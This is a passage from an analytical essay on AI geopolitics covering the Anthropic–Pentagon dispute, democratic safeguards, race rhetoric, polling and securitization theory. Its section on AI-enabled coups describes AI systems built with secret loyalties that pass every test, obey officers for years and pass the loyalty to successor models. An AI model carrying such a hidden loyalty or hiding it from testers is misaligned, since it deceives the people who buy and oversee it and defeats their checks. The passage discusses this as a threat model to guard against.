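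In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with surveillance.

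On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

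The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it six months to transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including non-military business.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said it reflected the same two concerns, by prohibiting domestic mass surveillance and keeping humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI also accepted the Pentagon's main demand, that the military could use the models for all lawful purposes. After public criticism, the two sides added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". As a competitor, he had reason to criticize the deal, but the issue is real. A contract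 that only repeats the law gives no protection where the law has a gap, as it does for data that agencies buy.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that officials had illegally punished the company for criticizing the government.

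Lin found little sign that anyone had feared sabotage. The government gave its entire rationale in a four-page memo, where it complained among other things that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, after Hegseth had signed the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but couldn't impose these sweeping penalties.

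The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case under a broader law from 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the majority held that a supplier, even one with noble intentions, can be a risk if it might manipulate a product so that it stops doing what the military needs. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress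 had meant the law for sabotage and deception, not for a company that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being called a threat to national security.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the petition (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026), which was still pending on 20 November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s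 Case Next?*, 2026). Anthropic has a ruling against the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

### What the dispute says about democratic safeguards

The government's best argument was democratic. Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" were trying to control the armed forces, and Amodei agrees that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. If AI companies are a danger too, it's odd to rely on one of them to restrain an elected government. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides disagreed about who should decide. But good intentions aren't a safeguard, because officials can change their minds and voters can replace them with people whose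 intentions are worse.

The dispute still looks very different from how the Chinese government treats a company that defies it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities stopped the stock market debut of his company Ant, which would have been the largest in history, and Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months. Amodei sued the government, won in one court, went on publishing essays about the abuse of state power, and took his company public in November.

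But the Pentagon could get what it wanted without winning in court. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. By September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). One company's refusal doesn't prevent a use of AI if its competitors will allow it. Only a law that binds the government could prevent it, which is a good reason to prefer Amodei's June proposals to his contract.

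The courts were also slow compared with AI. Lin's first order came within a month, but her full judgment took six, and the central legal question was still open nearly nine months after the ban. That is fast for a lawsuit, but in September Amodei thought a dangerous swarm of agents might be only 6 to 12 months away, so a leader with such AI might have seized power before the appeals ended.

The case therefore supports a modest version of the premise. American institutions restrained the government only partly, and the stakes for the government were low because it was losing one of several suppliers. Officials who expected AI to keep them in power permanently would have much more reason to ignore a judge.

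### Concentrated power as the main danger

If the danger comes from anyone having too much power, ensuring that the right side has it may be solving the wrong problem. Altman has moved toward this view, at least in his writing. In 2024 he told readers to choose between AI led by the United States and authoritarian AI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead offers a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralized way. He prefers the second and says OpenAI will resist the concentration of power. He doesn't mention China or autocracy.

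Altman's remedy is to give as many people as possible access to very capable AI, and to have democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, make the key decisions. But access doesn't give users control, because OpenAI trains the models they use, runs them on computers it owns or rents, and can change the models or close accounts. Altman expects there may be periods when OpenAI has to give users less freedom for the sake of safety. He is right that wide access would give citizens more means to defend themselves, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in it because it sells that access.

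Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, goes further in *All Watched Over*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory that he wrote after a discussion with Altman. He argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a careful laboratory or a well-behaved AI, and he rejects the idea that the "good guys must win" and then take charge. He credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses. He also points out that revolutions meant to free people have often produced new dictatorships, so a concentration of power that is meant to be temporary may last.

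This is a strong objection to the entente, because Amodei would concentrate AI first and promises to share it later. But Barak doesn't explain how to keep AI decentralized. He accepts that more computing power produces more intelligence, which favors whoever can afford the largest data centers. Giving everyone the most capable models would also give them to terrorists. China might not share its AI even if the democracies shared theirs, so a country worried about Beijing would still want a strong counterweight. Barak's argument works better as a demand about how democracies should organize their AI than as a reason for them not to have the best AI.

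### How a coup could happen in a democracy

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy.

The simplest way for a head of government to seize power is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Each replacement could look like an ordinary efficiency improvement until the leader gave an illegal order and nobody was left to refuse it.

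The second way is for someone inside an AI company to build a secret loyalty into its systems. The company might sell the army a system that passes every test and obeys officers for years, but is loyal to the company's chief executive. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, one disloyal generation could pass its loyalty on to the next. Buyers would have as much trouble detecting a secret loyalty as researchers have detecting misalignment.

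Finally, a few insiders could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and could use it for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design before anyone else had comparable help. This would require only a large enough gap between their AI and everyone else's, not disloyal soldiers or hidden instructions.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. But having several suppliers offers little protection if the government can exclude any that won't accept its terms, which makes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic more worrying.

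The entente could make some of these coups easier. A coalition has to keep its models secret to stop China from stealing them, which leaves fewer people able to examine a model and notice that someone is misusing it. Aschenbrenner expects the American government to end up running a single, heavily guarded project to build superintelligence. He trusts the Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders more than he trusts AI companies, whose special governance arrangements, he says, failed their first test. He has a point about the companies, since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he was back within five days. But generals could no longer block an illegal order by refusing it if AI could do their work.

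### Whether superintelligence would end democracy anyway

A more pessimistic view is that liberal democracy couldn't survive superintelligence, whoever built it and however good their intentions. Elected governments, like dictators, have looked after ordinary people partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need without a coup. If machines did the work and fought the wars, citizens might still have the right to vote, but they would have lost much of their power to enforce the result.

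Oil-rich countries give some idea of what could happen. Rulers who live off oil revenue don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and many of these countries are dictatorships. But Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered its oil in 1969, and it still is one, so a democracy with strong institutions can survive when its government stops depending on taxpayers for much of its money. Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to teach, run the courts and serve in the army, though, and no democracy has yet had to survive without needing its citizens for anything.

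If this view is right, a victory for the democracies would only delay the end of democracy, and it would matter much less who won. But the delay would have some value. Unlike a dictatorship, a country that enters this period with elections and courts has institutions to preserve, and it can at least try to write new protections into its laws while politicians still need votes.

### How much safer a democracy would be

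Defenders of the entente need only show that democracies are much safer than autocracies, and the historical evidence for this is good. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because voters punish leaders who let them starve. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was secretly collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Newspapers published the story, a court found the program illegal, and Congress ended it in 2015, which is hard to imagine happening in China.

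These examples also show the limits of the protection. The phone program ran in secret for years until Edward Snowden, an insider who believed it was wrong, exposed it. An agency that used AI systems as its analysts might have no insider who would do the same.

Democratic institutions also protect foreigners much less than citizens. Britain gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928 but still ruled India until 1947. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, and Bengalis could not vote out the government in London. Anthropic's own limits similarly ruled out mass surveillance of Americans but not of anyone else. If a coalition of democracies dominated the world, most of humanity could not vote in its elections, at least at first.

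How large the difference has to be depends on how much danger the coalition accepts to stay ahead. The earlier example of a coalition with an 18-month lead assumed that its victory would be harmless. Suppose instead that there is a chance *q* that the coalition's own leaders use their AI to make themselves unremovable, and a 90% chance that an autocracy would do so if it got ahead. As before, *m* is the chance of misalignment, *d* the chance that the autocracy overtakes, and *w* how bad unremovable rule is compared with misalignment. Then

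expected loss = m + (1 − m) × w × [0.9 × d + q × (1 − d)].

As before, spending 12 months of the lead on safety cuts the chance of misalignment from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance of being overtaken from 5% to 35%. The results below apply if having rulers who can't be removed is half as bad as misalignment.

| Chance that the coalition's leaders entrench themselves | Loss with no time spent on safety | Loss with 12 months spent on safety |
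|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 40.8% | 38.8% |

A coalition should take the year rather than hurry, unless it trusts itself. The two choices are equally good when *q* is about 27%. The numbers are invented, but they show why it isn't enough to say that democracies are better. If they are only somewhat better, winning is worth less and justifies less risk of misalignment.

The difference between living in the United States and living in China is still large. Americans can sue their government, publish its secrets and vote it out, and Chinese citizens can't. But much of that difference depends on governments needing people who can refuse or object, and they may need fewer of them every year. Amodei's safeguards would replace some of that protection with law, and Congress could pass them much more easily before a president can field an army without soldiers.

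## Whether the argument legitimizes racing

Critics often say that essays like Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's legitimize an AI race. They can mean at least four things by this, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Critics who say the argument legitimizes racing may mean that it *causes* racing, because people who accept it build AI faster than they otherwise would. To show this, they would have to find decisions that changed because of the argument, such as a program that officials started after reading the essays and for the reasons the essays give.

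They may mean that the argument fails to *justify* racing. That depends only on whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The argument's influence is a separate matter, because people can ignore a sound argument or start a race because of a bad one.

In the strict sense, an argument legitimizes a race if it excuses the race or makes it acceptable to people who would otherwise have objected. Showing this requires evidence that voters, legislators or AI researchers tolerate more risk after hearing about the prospect of an autocratic victory. The argument can have this effect even if it is false. A collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge warns that the power of the race framing doesn't come mainly from its accuracy.

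Finally, people may *stretch* the argument to defend conduct it doesn't support. To show this, a critic has to compare what the premises imply with the conduct somebody used them to defend.

### The critics of race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written a few months after China announced its plan to lead in AI. They treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate risks that could, between them, lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

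Ó hÉigeartaigh has since criticized the argument more bluntly, mainly for excusing racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the conclusion of his "The Most Dangerous Fiction", that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, argue that the real race is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

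Even if the critic is right, Amodei's argument depends only on the weaker premise that China would keep developing AI if the democracies stopped. Altman's claim that there is "no third option" is more vulnerable to the criticism.

There is much less evidence that the argument causes racing. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* calls rhetoric like Altman's a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that is a prediction. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a more concrete example. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American government's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This was a single remark, and it was about a government plan, not the essays.

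US policy also counts against the charge that the argument causes racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which suggests that it hasn't consistently been racing. A government that believed Aschenbrenner would be unlikely to let China buy better chips.

These critics aren't independent. Transformer, a news site about AI, based much of its article on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and his earlier work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as is the agreement among Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner.

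### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take on the claim that the argument justifies racing. They accept the assumptions that make a race look necessary, and then argue that the same assumptions make it self-defeating. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.
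2. Governments understand this and act rationally to survive.
3. A country that was losing the race would therefore have good reason to steal the leader's work, or attack before the leader finished.
4. An AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic to lose control of. It would also be hard to control, since it could get so far ahead only through very rapid progress.
5. The few people in charge of such an AI could overpower their own country's institutions too.
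6. Both countries would therefore be better off if neither built it, and each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

They conclude that governments should agree not to build superintelligence and check that everyone complies.

Their example gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a coordination game like the one in the RAND report. (The paper's table seems to list each pair of payoffs in the reverse of the usual order. Read the usual way, it would make holding back the best choice even against a racing rival, which contradicts the text.)

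If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a country should hold back too when

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever *p* is more than one in nine. The gap between 10 and 1 is invented, but it shows why Katzke and Futerman don't think inspections have to be anywhere near perfect.

It is plausible but far from certain that a losing rival would attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the leader had got, or thought it could still win. They dismiss the first possibility because a country whose rivals don't understand superintelligence has no reason to race them. But Aschenbrenner expects the CCP to "wake up" to AGI later, and a country might want to get ahead before that happens.

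Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, as Katzke and Futerman do, but give reasons to doubt that the loser would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but its players knew the game was about a race to transformative AI, and real governments may be slower to recognize such a race.

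The point about losing control applies better to Aschenbrenner, who expects an intelligence explosion, than to Amodei. Someone who wants to deny chips to China could hope to pull ahead gradually, because China would lack the hardware to follow. Katzke and Futerman reply that building a lead slowly gives rivals more time to interfere, and that gradual advances tend to spread across borders. China is only several months behind, which suggests that they are right about the spread, at least under the chip controls so far.

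The last step matters most, and it depends heavily on inspections. In another example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would build superintelligence unless an agreement cut the chance of China building it to below 10%.

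Advocates of racing usually assume that no agreement could do this. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, they argue more often that China would race anyway than that racing would be worthwhile even if it provoked China. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about an agreement because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary AI and to have no role yet in the wider economy. Inspectors could then examine it without learning many military secrets.

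That was easier to believe in 2024. AI companies now use models like the ones they sell to write most of their code and help build the next generation, and armed forces use them too, so an inspector would struggle to distinguish the forbidden project from the permitted business. Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes that traditional arms control doesn't suit AGI. One contributor, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could make the world more stable by shortening the period in which nobody knows who is ahead.

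Katzke and Futerman also conclude more than their assumption supports. They say they assume rational, well-informed governments only to test the case for racing, but then conclude that cooperation is achievable, which requires real governments to be rational and well informed. Statements by Trump and the Chinese Foreign Ministry in September 2026 give little sign that they are.

Anyone who accepts Katzke and Futerman's assumptions should still prefer an agreement that both sides can verify to winning the race, and should work hard to get one. But their argument doesn't show that racing is wrong while there is no agreement, because on their own numbers, a country whose rival is racing does better by racing (1) than by holding back (0).

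### How companies have used the rivalry

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the government's AI plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every proposal. OpenAI's requests included more data centers, more government use of AI, relief from state AI laws, and fewer copyright limits on training data. It warned that without access to such data, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI" (quoted in The Wire China).

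The fear of an autocratic victory gives some support to the request about copyright. If more books and articles make better models, the leading country has a reason to let its companies train on them, but not to let them do it for free. Congress could make rights holders license their work for a set fee, as it already does for recordings of songs, and the American lead would be about the same.

The campaign against state laws is harder to defend on these grounds. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that SB 1047, a California bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want a lead partly so that companies have time for this kind of work. If any delay for testing is unacceptable because China might catch up, companies can't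 use the lead to make their models safer.

SB 1047 is a good example of stretching but a weaker example of excusing. California's legislature passed the bill despite the campaign against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the main objection he gave was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The campaigns have grown since. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political group that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

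Pete Hegseth came closer to the essays' reasoning when he ordered the military to adopt AI faster. According to Lawfare, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The statement includes no estimate of either risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lower safety standards can themselves weaken a country, because adversaries can exploit unreliable AI in its defenses.

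Chip sellers draw the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than pushing China to make its own. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chips to China at about the time it published an AI plan with the tagline "Winning the Race".

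If people can cite the rivalry with China to argue both for selling it chips and for refusing to, then citing the rivalry does little to show which policy is right. But Nvidia isn't stretching Amodei's argument, because the two agree on little beyond who the opponent is. Nvidia rejects Amodei's view that denying chips is essential, and Amodei rejects the idea that America's aim should be to "diffuse our technology stack around the world".

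Some of this is ordinary lobbying. Scott Bade, an analyst quoted by GZERO Media, said of Altman's 2024 article that every new technology industry presents itself as essential to American power and asks for subsidies. The AI industry is unusual in how much it could ask for on these grounds. *The AI guys meet national security*, a newsletter essay about *Situational Awareness*, objects that Aschenbrenner brushes aside "well-intentioned but rigid climate commitments" so that natural gas can power enormous data centers. It also expects people who question the build-out to be accused of disloyalty.

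### What mentioning China does to public opinion

Polls give some idea of whether fear of China makes people more accepting of fast AI development. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project linked to former House speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader.

| Preferred policy | Before | After |
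|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid AI development in the United States | 66% | 50% |
| Let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |

This large change is what one would expect if the argument excuses racing, but the poll's design is weak. The pollsters didn't compare these people with a similar group who heard nothing about China, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed the purpose of the questions. The published summary also gives no date or sample size. Even after thinking about China, more people wanted limits than speed.

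GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a better-designed experiment, which researchers then at Oxford published in 2019. They randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a national security official on the need to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that an AI arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. The participants then said how strongly they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China, even if doing so had drawbacks.

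The article about staying ahead made little difference. Musk's warning was the only message with a clear effect. It reduced support for more military investment by 27%. This suggests it may be easier to frighten people about a race than to make them want to win one. But all the participants, including those who read no article, had first learned that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered without hearing this first. The questions were also about military spending rather than safety rules.

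Voters want both AI safety and a lead over China, but in more recent surveys most choose safety when they have to pick one. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules in April 2026, even if this might give China the lead. More Republicans favored regulation on these terms than opposed it. In a survey the year before, a majority had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

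In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, 50% favored enforced safety restrictions and 23% favored building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China, which seems to show the same thing. But the more popular option had the United States use its advantage to stop every country from building a powerful AI system, so people who badly wanted America to stay ahead could have chosen it too. The poll also came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution. Similarly, creative organizations whose members fear for their work commissioned the poll in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026).

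Many Americans want the United States to lead in AI, though support is not overwhelming. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Of these, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider it important, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who are more familiar with AI applications care more about leading.

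Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in AI, while 12% think the United States is. American models lead by most measures, so many people's fear of falling behind is based partly on a mistake. A company that warns of a Chinese lead would be telling many of them something they already believe.

Chinese people don't seem to be hostile to AI regulation either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This suggests that Americans aren't the only ones who want stricter rules, but it is weak evidence of what Beijing will do, since Chinese citizens can't vote for them.

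Overall, mentioning China probably weakens support for limits on AI without reversing it. Politicians may respond more strongly than voters. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says the fear of falling behind is a powerful political argument against AI regulation, and quotes senators from both parties on the need to beat China. At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

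### If a Chinese laboratory wrote the essay

One way to test the argument is to ask whether *The Adolescence of Technology* would be any less convincing if a Chinese laboratory had published it with the names of the countries swapped. In that version, China and its allies would have to get the best AI first, deny chips to the Americans and use their lead to set the terms.

*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) applies the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between *agent-neutral* and *agent-relative* reasons to American AI strategy. People can state an agent-neutral reason without mentioning who has it. For instance, everyone has a reason to reduce suffering because suffering is bad. Agent-relative reasons depend on a particular person's role or relationships. An American president, for example, has a duty to protect Americans that a Chinese leader doesn't have.

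The danger that AI escapes control gives everyone the same reason for caution, so a Chinese version of the essay could keep that part unchanged. It could also keep the fear of being at a rival's mercy, but with the US as the rival, because each government has a duty to protect its own people from the other. That argument would sound quite reasonable in Beijing. Katzke and Futerman observe that Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives China clear grounds to worry. For the CCP, 1991 was the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union dissolved.

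Mutual fear can explain why both sides race, but it can't show an outsider which of them should win. For that, Amodei needs the claim that democracies are safer holders of such power. This claim is agent-neutral, meaning that it doesn't depend on which side one belongs to, and it fails if the countries are swapped. A Chinese author could not truthfully write that China's voters and courts would restrain its leaders. The author could make a stronger case about relations with other countries, perhaps by comparing China's record since 1979 with the American invasion of Iraq.

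The argument therefore passes this test best when it is about how governments treat their own citizens. But in that form it gives the least support to racing, because an American lead would not protect people in China from their own government. The fear of being dominated by the other country would support a race, but people in either country could make that argument. People in Taiwan would still have good reason to prefer Amodei's version.

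Cibralic proposes that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible. Leaders could favor their own citizens only within that limit. This would rule out Hegseth's trade-off if imperfect alignment could end in catastrophe. But Amodei thinks a permanent autocracy would be catastrophic and irreversible too. If he is right, both choices carry an unacceptable risk, and the limit gives leaders no way to decide between them.

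Pairing authoritarian dominance with human extinction could do the most to excuse a race by making some risk to everyone's life look acceptable. No government would be justified in taking that risk if losing to China were an ordinary national setback. The pairing could have this effect even if it is correct, but anyone who relies on it should be able to say why a Chinese victory would be permanent.

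### What Amodei can say in reply

Amodei can fairly say that the race and talk of it predate his essays. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind China. In 2021 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and five times as much military spending on AI. The 2022 chip controls also came before any of the essays.

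Altman can't use this defense as easily. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Amodei's proposals are also hard to explain if he only wants an excuse to go fast. The mandatory tests he proposed in June would apply to Anthropic too, and he says stricter measures may be necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make companies disclose their safety procedures, while OpenAI was asking Washington for relief from state rules. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls, which an industry association that represents Amazon, one of Anthropic's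 biggest investors, has opposed.

Amodei's record on this point is imperfect, because he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, fearing that rules written too early would miss the real dangers. But he isn't to blame when a lobbyist misuses his argument by quoting him on the danger of China and leaving out the tests. Nor is he to blame when chip sellers, who reject his main recommendation, misuse it.

Amodei is more responsible for how the argument applies to Anthropic itself. People who worry about AI escaping control are the most likely to object when a company builds more powerful models. He gives them a reason not to by arguing that autocracies will build such AI if careful companies in democracies don't. Polls of ordinary voters don't show how well this argument persuades safety researchers. The July 2026 statement about buying time suggests that it hasn't silenced them, but they signed it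 as employees of the companies in the race.

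## How the essays resemble state security arguments

Governments often justify secrecy, spending and limits on freedom as necessary for the nation's survival. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave the American government surveillance powers that it would have struggled to get in calmer times. Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner hold no public office, but they argue in much the same way in parts of their essays.

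### Securitization theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde analyzed arguments of this kind in *Security* (1998). They thought an issue becomes a security issue when somebody presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. They called this process *securitization*. Danger alone isn't enough, in their view. For example, smoking kills far more Americans than terrorism does, but no president has declared an emergency over it.

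The Patriot Act illustrates the parts of the theory. President George W. Bush, the main speaker, presented further terrorism as a threat to the survival of the American nation, which was the *referent object* (the thing presented as threatened). The audience, Congress and ultimately the voters, had to accept exceptional measures that included new powers to search homes secretly and collect private records.

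If the audience doesn't accept the argument, the speaker has made only a *securitizing move*. Winston Churchill spent much of the 1930s warning, correctly, that German rearmament threatened Britain's survival, but for years most of Parliament didn't accept this. The theory explains how people argue about danger, so showing that Amodei or Aschenbrenner argues like a defense minister doesn't show that he is wrong.

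Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde were still wary of securitization and generally preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics. Ordinary politics is slow partly because people get to object. Treating an issue as a matter of survival cuts those objections short and gives more power to whoever promises protection.

### Three passages

The theory fits Aschenbrenner best. In the China chapter of Situational Awareness, he writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. He ends by calling AGI an existential challenge to American national security and saying it's time to treat it as one. This is almost exactly the step that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe. He wants to "rapidly and radically" lock down the AI laboratories, and he says American AI companies have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence services.

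Aschenbrenner wrote for both the AI researchers of San Francisco, whom he accuses of ignoring national security, and the government in Washington, which he thought had not yet grasped the importance of AI. The essay reached people close to power, since Ivanka Trump recommended it online in September 2024. But few of his political proposals had made progress by May 2026, so in the theory's terms his essay was mostly a securitizing move.

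Aschenbrenner says the free world is under threat and wants to protect it. Once America has clearly won, he would offer China a deal that includes "noninterference in their affairs", which would presumably let the CCP keep its power at home. The deal would not help people who live under the party and fear that AI will make its rule permanent.

Altman's passage in *Who will control the future of AI?* resembles a state security argument less closely. He tells readers that it's time to decide between American-led and authoritarian AI, because "there is no third option", but he describes a threat to a good future, not to anyone's survival. His remedies, such as data centers, power plants and export rules, are mostly matters legislators deal with every year.

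Altman's passage does present a forced choice, as security arguments do. A reader who accepts that choice can't ask for a slower pace or an agreement with China.

Amodei writes in January 2026 of an "existential imperative" to stop the CCP from taking the lead in AI. He also asks readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state, and that a country of 50 million geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks a competent adviser would probably describe this to the head of state as the most serious national security threat in a century, if not ever.

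The threat in that imaginary report is the country of geniuses itself, not China, and the adviser first asks what it intends. Dictators come in only with the third question, as people who might control it. Amodei is therefore defending both humanity against AI and democracy against autocrats. The standard theory barely covers a speaker who warns of two dangers when the measures against one could make the other worse.

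The theory fits Amodei worst on exceptional measures. He rejects the attitude that no action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake, because he thinks it leads to a backlash. He wants laws to be as simple and light as they can be while still working, partly because they coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right. The law he proposed in June is an ordinary statute, limited to four named risks and with protection against political favoritism. He also asks for new limits on government surveillance. Someone trying to take AI out of normal politics would be unlikely to propose either.

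Amodei is less restrained about foreign policy. He writes that he doesn't think there is "any other way" than arming democracies with AI, which is close to Altman's "no third option". He wants a coalition with enough military power to contain autocracies, and says some uses of AI for repression should count as crimes against humanity. He treats AI as much closer to an emergency between states than inside democracies, where he treats it as a matter for ordinary law for now but expects that stronger measures may become necessary later.

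### What American officials wrote

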